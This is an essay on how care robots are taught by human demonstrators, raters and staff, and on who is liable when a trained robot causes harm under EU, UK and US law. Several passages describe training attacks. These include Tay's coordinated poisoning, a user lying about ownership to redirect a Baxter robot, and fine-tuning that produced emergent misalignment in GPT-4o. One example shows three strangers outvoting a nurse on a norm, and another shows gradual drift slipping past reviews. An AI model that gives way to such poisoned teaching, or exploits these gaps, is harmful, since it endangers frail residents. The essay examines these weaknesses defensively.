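Higher pay alone may not solve the problem. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered online workers different amounts to sort images and solve word puzzles. Higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. The method of payment had more effect on quality. People paid for each completed puzzle did better work, for less money, than people paid for each word they found. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for good work improved quality only on tasks where extra effort could produce a better result.

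Handing over a cup is probably such a task, so a bonus for careful demonstrations could help. A bonus would be riskier for moral ratings, because companies often judge raters by how much they agree with one another, and a bonus for agreement would reward them for guessing what others think. Paying trainers an hourly wage that covers pauses, giving them regular breaks and not ranking them publicly by volume would at least remove the main reasons to cheat.

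### Training by anyone

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of teaching in bad faith. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it. It soon posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. He acknowledged that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

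Some of the worst messages from Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from users who told it to repeat their words, so it hadn't necessarily learned them. Microsoft didn't publish enough detail to show how much came from learning. Either way, strangers decided what Tay posted to everyone else. Later research supports the worry about letting strangers train a system, because even a small share of malicious feedback can alter a language model.

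A care robot would meet fewer strangers than Tay did, but it might learn from visitors, agency staff and remote workers whom nobody at the home has met.

### Who may teach which behaviour

The first control is to limit which behaviours each person can teach. A resident could change how often the robot reminds her, but not how it treats her neighbour. A night nurse could change how quickly it calls her, but couldn't teach it to keep pressuring people who refuse. A visitor couldn't teach it anything lasting. Anyone should be able to stop the robot, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a bad lesson.

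Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot at Yale that could tell one person's rights from another's. Their software stores general rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means the robot may not throw away anything somebody owns. It also stores permissions for particular objects and the probability that each person owns each object. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule against throwing it away has a strength of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that strength exceeds a threshold set by the user.

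A single reprimand, "No Baxter, that's mine!", can teach the robot that the speaker owns the object, that it may not throw that object away, and that the same rule covers the speaker's other belongings. The robot guesses which objects those are from their position, their colour and when each person last handled them.

The researchers tested the software on 20 simulated blocks with three owners. When it had definite ownership information and permissions for every block, its learned rules were right 99.5% of the time. With uncertain ownership and permissions for a quarter of the blocks, they were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a system that treated everything as allowed. In another test, the software had to throw away every block except those the norms protected. It made about 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with the 15 it would have made by treating everything as allowed.

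They then filmed a real Baxter, a two-armed robot. It tried to discard an object, but the owner, a user called Xuan, stopped it. When Jake later told it to throw the object away, it refused and apologised. Jake then claimed to be the sole owner and repeated the order, and the robot obeyed.

Tan and colleagues studied how robots learn about ownership, not how to protect them from people who lie about who they are. But any system for teaching robots permissions has to deal with such lies. If a man can get the permissions meant for a resident's daughter by telling the robot that he is the resident's son, the permissions protect nobody. The robot needs evidence that doesn't come from the person making the claim, such as a staff badge or the resident's own confirmation.

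Even with reliable identification, permissions can't stop an authorised nurse from teaching badly. Teaching a robot one behaviour may also change others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This was a text model with an extreme kind of training, but the result is a reason to test how a robot treats patients even when a nurse has only taught it to hurry in corridors.

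### Norms that nobody may teach

Some lessons are unacceptable no matter who teaches them. For example, a robot shouldn't learn to hide pills in a competent resident's food, even if everyone on the night shift recommends it.

Software that learns norms by combining what people tell it has no protection against this. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a program that reads sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus." It records the behaviour, the context, how common the behaviour is, and whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. The program combines evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave part of the evidence unassigned when a source is doubtful or a statement is ambiguous. If two sources give weights m₁ and m₂ to the possible answers, the combined weight of answer c is

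m(c) = Σ m₁(a) × m₂(b) / (1 − K)

The sum covers every pair of answers, a and b, that overlap in exactly c. K is the total weight of the pairs that contradict each other, and dividing by 1 − K discards them.

In an invented example, a nurse tells the program that hiding pills in food is impermissible. The program rates her as a trusted source, so it gives her statement a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 unassigned. Strangers then tell it that hiding pills is obligatory. It rates them as less trusted, so it gives each of their statements a weight of only 0.5.

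| Strangers | Impermissible | Obligatory | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

Under the formula, three strangers are enough to outweigh the nurse. The formula counts their input as independent, but they may have coordinated it, as Tay's attackers did.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023), Olson and Forbus gave a norm-learning program moral axioms that its teachers couldn't overturn, along with logical rules for applying them. Given an axiom against harming people and the knowledge that hitting is a kind of harm, the program can conclude that hitting is wrong even if every teacher recommends it. It can still learn conventions from its teachers, such as where people may eat.

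One study adapted a questionnaire that psychologists use to test whether children distinguish moral wrongs from broken conventions, and trained a program on statements that contradicted ordinary morality. It reported that the program could still judge the moral cases correctly and that it learned the conventions. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) used 34 moral questions and 75 about conventions, some set in an "inverted world". These are small tests of software that reads sentences, and a robot would also have to recognise that its own actions count as harm.

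Whoever writes the axioms has more power than any later teacher, because the program rejects any lesson that conflicts with them, good or bad. With an axiom like Asimov's First Law, a resident might never be able to teach the robot to accept her refusal. Olson defines morality as objective norms that may not exist in the minds of any population. On that view a vote can't establish the right axioms, but somebody has to write them. The mixed panel that writes a robot's principles seems the best choice for this. It should keep the axioms few, publish them, and test each one on cases where obeying it would be wrong.

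### Comparing raters with each other

Companies that buy ratings usually mix in test questions whose answers they already know and measure how often each rater agrees with the others. Both checks catch people who click at random. They are less useful against raters who consult a chatbot, who could pass every test question without using their own judgement. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers in a small study used a language model for a summarising task.

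Agreement checks can also remove careful people who hold a minority view. Suppose 90% of the comparisons are easy, and a careful rater matches the majority on 90% of those. The rest concern refusals, which the majority favours accepting. As in the earlier pill example, people in group A favour accepting them 80% of the time and people in group B 20%. If the company drops anyone who matches the majority less than 85% of the time overall, it will tend to keep careful raters from group A, who match 89% of the time on average, and drop equally careful raters from group B, who match 83% of the time.

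| Rater | Easy cases | Refusals | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, group A | 90% | 80% | 89% | stays |
| Careful, group B | 90% | 20% | 83% | leaves |
| Group A, guesses one time in ten | 86% | 77% | 85.1% | stays |

The check leads the company to keep a careless rater and drop a careful one. If group B were the larger group, the same check would remove the people who wanted the robot to accept a refusal. In a pool made up mostly of staff, those people could be the residents.

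A lone dissenter may also have noticed something the others missed. Nine raters might approve of a gentle second reminder while the tenth, a former nurse, sees that the resident is suddenly confused and needs a doctor. To avoid dropping raters like her, a company could measure agreement only on questions with checkable answers. On moral questions, it could repeat the entry test's check that each rater's own answers are consistent, and ask dissenters for their reasons before dropping anyone.

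### Review before release

A bad correction does limited damage while it stays in one robot. Somebody should therefore review it before the company copies it to others.

Human reviewers often have little time for each recording. HK01's *中國最大「人形機械人訓練學校」揭秘 24小時狂練炒菜拖地燙衣服* describes a Shanghai data centre that in 2025 had 100 demonstrators and more than 30 data reviewers, and produced 30,000 to 50,000 recordings a day. If 30 reviewers watched every recording in eight-hour shifts, they would have 17 to 29 seconds for each. In that time a reviewer could spot a dropped cup, but probably wouldn't notice that the demonstrator stood too close to someone.

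Companies can also run the old and new versions of a robot through the same simulated refusals and compare their responses. This catches sudden changes but may miss gradual ones. If reviewers investigate only updates that make a third reminder at least 5 percentage points more likely, a robot that becomes 1 point more likely to give that reminder each week will pass every review, even though the increase will reach 30 points after 30 weeks. Reviewers can detect this by comparing each version with the one they first approved, as well as with last week's.

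### Knowing who taught what

A provenance record shows which trainer contributed each piece of training, and when. It could also include how long the trainer had been working, which instructions they had received and how the company paid them. If a robot starts hurrying residents, an engineer could use the record to check whether its training recordings came from one studio or from the last hours of the night shift. The record might also serve as evidence in court.

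Records can be unreliable because workers can share accounts, and long chains of subcontractors make it hard to know who did what under which instructions. World Journal mentions an organiser in rural Shanxi who recruited village women to record their work. Word that the requirements had changed didn't reach her through the chain in time, and the women had to return the equipment within days.

Records also threaten trainers' privacy. A nurse may hesitate to correct the robot if her manager can see every correction, and a resident may not want the home to know that she voted for a robot that leaves people alone. Companies could identify trainers in the record by code number instead of name, and have someone outside the home's management keep the list that matches numbers to names.

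### Auditing the trained robot

Lessons that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so even faultless training records wouldn't show how a robot will behave. An auditor has to test the robot itself, preferably in situations its developers haven't seen.

Rare faults take many tests to find. If a robot wrongly pressures a resident after 1% of refusals, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no fault in n tests is 0.99ⁿ. An auditor who runs 100 tests will miss the fault 37% of the time, and one who runs 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. Simulation makes it practical to run hundreds of tests, but the robot may behave differently with a real person. Thousands of tests won't reveal a fault that appears only when the resident's son is in the room if none of them includes a son.

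### Removing a trainer's contributions

If a demonstrator turns out to have faked her recordings, the company can easily delete the files. Removing their influence from a robot that has already learned from them is much harder, because training spreads that influence across all the numbers in the policy. The surest method is to retrain the robot without her data, which can be very expensive.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. With 40 demonstrators in ten groups of four, removing one person would mean retraining only one model, about a tenth of the work. But each model would have learned from just four people. Combining the models' answers is also more dangerous in a robot than in software that sorts pictures.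 If half the models would pass a resident on her left and half on her right, averaging their answers would steer the robot into her.

Honest trainers may want to withdraw too. Kikar HaShabbat's *האנשים שמצלמים את חייהם* reports that companies that pay people in India, Nigeria, Argentina and elsewhere to film their chores sometimes claim the right to use the footage indefinitely. Some workers who asked what would happen if they wanted it deleted did not get a clear answer. Companies should tell trainers before they start whether withdrawal means deleting the video, leaving it out of future training, or retraining robots already in use.

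The company also needs to find every robot that carries the bad training. In 2017 the European Parliament called for a register of certain advanced robots, which could help if it also recorded each robot's software version.

### Who supervises the supervisors

People who check trainers need some independence from those who profit from the output. The supervisor in the Guyu Lab story had his own target to meet, and although he paced the room and watched the figures, one of his top three workers was faking movements.

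The Parliament's proposed code for research ethics committees says that a committee's review must be independent of the research, and it warns against conflicts of interest between reviewers and the organisation's management. Reviewers need appropriate expertise and training in ethics. The code also has them monitor projects after approval, in proportion to the risk, and consider withdrawing approval if a study becomes unethical. A committee for robot training would need the same power, because a robot that keeps learning may soon differ from the one it approved.

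Independent oversight achieves little if management can ignore its decisions. In 2022 the outside ethics board of Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The public resignations probably had more influence than the vote. A care-home committee should be able to block an update, and should have a regulator to report to if the home overrules it.

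Outside supervisors also need records to inspect. The European Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records everything the machine does, including the logic behind its decisions. It also held that people must always be able to get an AI system's computations in a form they can understand. Providing this is realistic for a list of rules like the one in the Yale robot, but nobody can yet do it reliably for a large neural network. A recorder on a robot run by such a network would mostly show what the robot sensed and did.

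The EU's AI Act imposes duties of both kinds on high-risk systems, from the postponed dates described earlier. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean training data, and to check it for bias and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The standard on errors suits labels such as "cup" and "spoon", but the article doesn't define an error in a moral rating. A company could treat every minority answer as an error and delete it, though this might create the kind of bias the article requires it to look for. The requirement for representative data also doesn't give people affected by a robot a right to help train it.

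Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system. Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs could show that a robot reminded a resident three times on Tuesday, but they don't have to show who taught it to do so. The Act's separate documentation rules cover where the data came from and how the provider labelled it, but don't require a record for each trainer. An inspector with both the log and a general description of the data could therefore still be unable to tell which studio, rater or nurse taught the robot to give the third reminder.

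## Who pays when a trained robot does harm

If a robot hurts a resident while giving her a third reminder, she needs somebody to pay for her treatment, whether or not anyone can tell from the logs who trained it to keep asking. The European Parliament suggested a way to divide such costs in its 2017 resolution on robots. Under paragraph 56, a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's autonomy, its capacity to learn and the length of its training.

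### Where paragraph 56 came from

Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote the first version in 2016, using the words "education" and "teacher". As in the final text, a longer education made the teacher more responsible, but in her draft a robot's greater autonomy also lowered the responsibility of "other parties". Delvaux didn't say who would take over their share, though the robot itself seems most likely. She also called for rules under which a machine could be partly or entirely responsible for its acts, and wanted the European Commission to explore making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would make good any damage they caused.

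A robot has no money of its own. In Pinsent Masons' *EU laws should recognise liability of robots, says MEP*, the lawyer Stephan Appt pointed out that people suing a robot would need a fund to claim from, and he expected manufacturers to provide it.

In the final resolution, members kept electronic personhood only as a long-term possibility and insisted that, for now, a human must be responsible. A robot's greater autonomy now increased its trainer's responsibility instead of reducing everyone else's. Delvaux had planned to make strict liability, a duty to compensate without proof of fault, the general rule, but members instead asked the Commission to weigh it against a "risk management" approach, which places liability on whoever can minimise the risk and deal with its effects.

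The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, but it only made recommendations and made nobody liable. Three months later the Commission announced work on product liability, product safety and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, according to the National Law Review, but it never turned paragraph 56 into law. In 2020 the Parliament suggested another scheme, which based liability on control over a system's risks, but the Commission didn't take that up either. The scheme could have covered a company that continuously defined a system's features and supplied its data, however long the training took.

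### Should longer training mean a larger bill?

The most obvious problem with paragraph 56 is that careful trainers often take longer. The resolution contains no formula, but an invented one shows what could go wrong. Let A be the robot's autonomy, from 0 to 1, and T the hours of training. The trainer then pays this share of any damages:

share = A × T / (T + 100)

With A at 0.8 and 100 hours of training, the trainer's share is 40%. If the robot causes an average of €400 of damage a year, she expects to pay €160. Spending another 100 hours teaching it how to react when residents refuse things would raise her share to 53%. If the extra lessons halve the damage, she expects to pay €107. But if they reduce it by only 10%, to €360, she expects to pay €192, even though the robot does less damage. Under this formula, she pays less only if the extra lessons prevent more than a quarter of the damage.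 A trainer who stopped after ten hours would have a share of 7%.

Paragraph 56 is also hard to apply when thousands of people shape one behaviour. If 1,000 raters were jointly responsible for 40% of a €20,000 injury, each would owe €8, far less than the cost of suing them. Most could also truthfully say that their own ratings made no difference. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters came from group A, removing any one rater from a large pool would not change the robot's behaviour.

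The Parliament also wanted courts to distinguish between skills a robot gets from training and skills it learns on its own. Many robots' skills come from both. Raters might reward a robot for getting residents to swallow their pills promptly, and the robot might then discover in simulation that holding a person's forearm makes them swallow faster. No trainer showed the robot that hold, but it wouldn't have learned it without the ratings. An engineer could retrain the robot without those ratings to see whether the behaviour disappeared, but few courts would want to pay for this.

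The best defence of paragraph 56 is that it uses the length of training as a measure of the trainer's control over the robot, not of her fault. Someone who has trained a robot for two years has had many chances to notice and correct a bad habit, so making her pay for harm gives an incentive to the person able to prevent it. This fits the Parliament's interest in risk management. The paragraph also applies only after the parties who bear "ultimate responsibility" have been identified, so it can be read as a way of dividing liability between them.

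Tying liability to control is sensible, but hours spent training a robot are a poor measure of control. A demonstrator may spend 3,000 hours making recordings without any say in which ones the company uses. Whoever writes the robot's principles could do more to change its behaviour in an afternoon. To assess control, a court would do better to ask who could have changed the behaviour and who knew that it needed changing.

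### When nobody could have predicted it

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face harm for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

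One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. For example, we can judge a care home's choice to let an unpredictable robot handle frail people. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people decide who will answer for a technology while they are developing it. A company could also agree in advance to pay for any harm its robot does.

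These replies work better for compensation than for blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four responsibility gaps, including one in culpability and another in public accountability. Closing one may leave the others open. An insurer can pay for a resident's treatment without anyone explaining to her family why the robot kept hold of her. John Danaher (2016) predicted that people would look for someone to punish even when no one deserved it.

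People assigning blame for harm done by a robot may well pick the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby human who had little control over it. She compared this person to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the person takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. Her examples included the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

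In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had designed a job in which she had to watch a car and rarely had to intervene.

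In a care home, the night nurse is exposed to blame much as the safety driver is. She is in the building, her name is on the rota, and she may have corrected the robot last week. Demonstrators are usually safer from blame because nobody at the home knows who they are, but basing liability on the length of training could remove that protection.

### What the European Union's product law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so two identical robots in one home could come under different laws if one is older. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that both laws will apply in parallel for about ten years.

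Under the new directive, software is a product and its developer is a manufacturer. A manufacturer must compensate people for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it wasn't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety the public is entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale and the needs of the people the product is meant for. Those needs matter a great deal when the users are very old.

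The European Union comes close to answering Matthias in its introduction to the directive, where it states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm this behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls. Being able to send updates counts as control.

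Another defence leaves part of Matthias's gap open. A manufacturer doesn't have to pay if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available, though member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances. The defence should rarely succeed if testers could have found the problem by asking an actor to refuse a pill and pull her arm away.

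People who retrain a robot can become liable too, but only if they modify it substantially, outside the manufacturer's control, and then supply it or put it into service commercially. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the robot's purpose, type or performance in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification. A manufacturer that advertises a robot as teachable would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee users teaching it.

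A training contractor's liability is less clear. If it supplies a trained model, it has probably made a component and can be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer. If it only sells recordings, it may fall outside the directive, which excludes services as such and mere information. No court had settled this when the directive was adopted, and contractors have an obvious reason to call their work a service.

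The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. A resident can claim under it for a broken arm or medically recognised psychological damage, but not merely because a robot discriminated against her, invaded her privacy or kept pressuring her until she took a pill she didn't want.

An EU directive sets out laws that governments must pass, and until they do, a resident generally can't use it to sue a private company. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that Ireland's government expected to meet the 9 December deadline but hadn't published a draft law.

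### The law the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. This would have been useful in claims against defendants other than the robot's manufacturer, such as a contractor or a care home. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

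The AI Act imposes duties and fines, but it doesn't give an injured resident a general right to compensation. Some of the debate concerns harm before a product goes on sale. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible during testing. With robots, trainers are often the people most exposed at that stage because they stand next to unfinished machines all day. If a robot injures a demonstrator, she may have to rely on workplace injury law.

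Individual countries can go further on fault. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, Italian courts can order a defendant or a third party to disclose an AI system's logs and technical documents. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains that where the AI Act has been breached, courts presume that the breach caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. The decree also makes it an offence to fail, intentionally or through gross negligence, to provide required safeguards while training a high-risk system, if this endangers people. Since the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, these provisions will probably have little effect on care robots until those duties apply.

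### Careless trainers and their employers

A resident could also sue for negligence. She would have to show that somebody owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. A trainer could owe her this duty without having met her. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Britain's highest court held that a drinks manufacturer owed a duty to a consumer it had no contract with.

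Proving that a demonstrator was careless would be harder. She can say that she followed the company's instructions, handled an actor who didn't mind, and never learned how the robot would use the recording. If the company discarded every recording with a pause in it, the company is mainly at fault. It is also difficult to prove that her recordings caused the harm, because they were one set among many.

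Who pays for harm can depend on who had control. In the English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, but halved the instructor's damages because he had shared control of the car. A nurse who tells a robot to hold a resident's arm while she watches has similar control, unlike a demonstrator who recorded the movement a year earlier.

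An employer must usually compensate people for wrongs its employees commit in their work, a rule called vicarious liability. The rule doesn't normally cover independent contractors. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays wasn't vicariously liable for assaults allegedly committed by a self-employed doctor who examined job applicants for the bank. A robot company that buys videos from gig workers could argue that they are independent contractors too. If that argument succeeded, a claimant could sue only the worker for the worker's own mistake.

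Countries differ on whether the employee also has to pay. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver ran over his father, who was his workmate. The employer's insurer paid the father, then recovered the money from the son. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. French employees who stay within their assigned task are generally immune from claims by the people they injure. In Germany, an employer can escape one form of liability for its workers by proving that it chose and supervised them carefully, so entry tests and supervision could affect who pays.

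### American law and the cases so far

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, at least where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle.

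American claimants can also find that each defendant owes only part of the compensation. In August 2025 a Florida jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million as punishment. Under the EU directive, by contrast, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which then divide the cost among themselves.

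In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument.

None of these decisions concerned the people who demonstrated or rated the system's behaviour. An American case about training humans is a rough comparison. In *Glorvigen v. Cirrus* (2012), the families of two men killed in a plane crash argued that the manufacturer should have given the pilot a particular flying lesson. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had to warn of dangers but had no duty to train the pilot. A robot maker couldn't rely on that reasoning, because training the robot is part of making the product.

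### The pill and the injured arm

Suppose a care home in Ireland buys a robot in 2027, after the Irish parliament has passed the new law. A competent resident refuses her evening pill. The robot offers it a third time and takes hold of her forearm to steady her hand. As she pulls away, it tightens its grip and breaks her arm. Her losses come to €30,000.

Investigators find that a demonstrator recorded the hold with an actor who never resisted. The demonstrator's employer, a training contractor, had rejected recordings that included a pause. The manufacturer never tested the robot with someone pulling away, and it let anyone in the room give the robot lasting instructions. The resident's daughter had told the robot to insist until her mother took the pill. The home noticed bruises on two other residents that month but kept using the robot.

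The hours and amounts in the table are invented. The middle column applies paragraph 56 using only length of training, since the robot's autonomy is the same for everybody. The last column shows one plausible result under current law after everyone has paid what they owe each other.

| Party | Hours of training | Bill by hours | Possible bill under current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 5,900 | €17,700 | €18,000 |
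| Training contractor | 3,900 | €11,700 | €3,000 |
| Individual demonstrator | 100 | €300 | €0 |
| Care home | 99 | €297 | €9,000 |
| Daughter | 1 | €3 | €0 |

If liability is divided by hours, the daughter owes €3 for what may have been the decisive instruction. The care home owes €297, although it knew about the bruises and could have switched the robot off. But paragraph 56 also refers to "the actual level of instructions given to the robot". If a court gave that phrase as much weight as the hours, the daughter might owe about half, because she gave the only direct order to insist. A rule under which she could owe either €3 or €15,000 wouldn't help the parties to settle.

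Under current law, the resident would probably claim against the manufacturer first. She could claim the full €30,000 if the robot was defective, and a care robot that tightens its grip on a frail person who is pulling away almost certainly is. The daughter's instruction wouldn't reduce that amount, because under the directive a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If the resident herself had carelessly taught the robot to hold on, the court could reduce her compensation. A clause in the home's purchase contract couldn't limit her claim.

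She could also sue the home for negligence, because its staff knew about the bruises. The home might reply that it relied on the manufacturer's safety testing, which would be reasonable for the first bruise but less so for the second. As an employer, the home would be liable for a nurse's careless instructions. It wouldn't be vicariously liable for the robot as it would for an employee, because a robot can't commit a legal wrong.

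After paying, the manufacturer could seek contributions from the other parties. Irish courts set each contribution at what is just, given that party's fault. The home might pay 30% for ignoring the bruises. The contractor might pay 10% for rejecting pauses, or more if its contract promised recordings that were safe for frail people. The demonstrator would probably pay nothing because she followed instructions. If she had faked the recordings, she would be at fault, but her employer would still be more likely to face the claim.

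The daughter's liability is harder to determine. A court could decide that she was careless in giving a bad instruction. But she had no training, and she could reasonably assume that a care robot wouldn't break her mother's arm to carry out a request. The manufacturer could have prevented the problem by not letting visitors teach the robot to insist.

### What a licence or a training record would prove

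The resident must normally prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, including documents it must compile from its existing records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the robot was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect was likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the robot's AI works. The court can also find her robot defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective.

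Great Britain might adopt something similar. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which covers England and Wales, is open until 14 January 2027. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) describes a proposal for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. A defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove it. In the pill case, the resident's compensation would start at €15,000 if the manufacturer accepted the defect.

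A licence for demonstrators would make little difference to a resident suing the manufacturer unless it was part of product safety law. If that law required licensed demonstrators for recordings of physical care, to prevent injuries like hers, she could show that the demonstrator was unlicensed and the court would presume a defect. In a negligence case, the missing licence might prove little. New York's highest court held in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) that a chiropractor's lack of a licence wasn't in itself evidence of negligence towards a patient who became paralysed. She still had to show that he had treated her without proper skill. A licence can also help a defendant. For example, a German employer could use it as evidence of careful hiring, even if the demonstrator gripped too tightly during the recording.

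A provenance record would help mainly with disputes between companies. Suppose three studios supplied 50%, 30% and 20% of the recordings of people handling arms. With only these figures, a manufacturer can't show that any one studio was more likely than not the source of the dangerous grip. If the record shows that 45 of the 60 recordings most similar to the grip came from the second studio, the manufacturer has a much stronger case against that studio. The similarity still isn't proof, because the robot may have learned the grip elsewhere, but engineers can use it to choose which recordings to remove when they retrain a test copy.

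When no record shows who caused a harm, courts sometimes divide the damages by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed this for a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it, because a daughter often couldn't tell which company had made her mother's pills. If a court did the same here, a studio that made half the recordings would pay half of what the studios owed together, even if its recordings were the gentlest. Careful studios would therefore have good reason to want records.

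Manufacturers may have mixed feelings about keeping training records. A record might show that a company ignored complaints about a studio for six months, and a court can't order the company to disclose a record it never kept. The directive's presumption for missing logs covers legally required logs of the robot's operation, but not a list of who trained it. Lawmakers could require training records for robots that handle people and extend the presumption to those records. The records should identify studios and instructions as well as individuals, or they will mostly help companies blame individual demonstrators.

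### Insurance or personal liability

Making trainers pay for their own mistakes sounds like a good way to make them careful. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if she omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

A precaution is worth taking when its cost, B, is less than P × L, where L is the loss and P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of that loss. Suppose a demonstrator would lose €10 in pay by repeating a recording more gently, and this would make a €30,000 injury 0.1 percentage points less likely. The precaution is worth €30, so she should take it. But if she has only €2,000 to lose, her own expected saving is €2, so the threat of a lawsuit gives her too little reason to give up €10.

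€30,000 would be more than three years' pay for the worker Guyu Lab described, who earns 180 yuan a day. Liability on that scale would frighten her without compensating the resident. It might also lead nurses to stop correcting robots, even when a correction would make the robots safer. Dismissal and a refusal to pay for faked work seem better sanctions for most trainers, with personal lawsuits kept for deliberate harm.

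Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that there was money to compensate victims. Delvaux's draft required producers to insure, while the final resolution called for a scheme that took account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. Both added a fund for cases without insurance. The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund. A limit might make insurance cheaper, but it would also give companies less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

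Insurance can make people less careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states between 1970 and 1998 and found evidence that more car insurance led to more traffic deaths. They also estimated that laws limiting drivers' liability raised deaths by about 6%. Robot companies could also become less careful if they paid a flat premium, although they differ from drivers and have reputations to lose.

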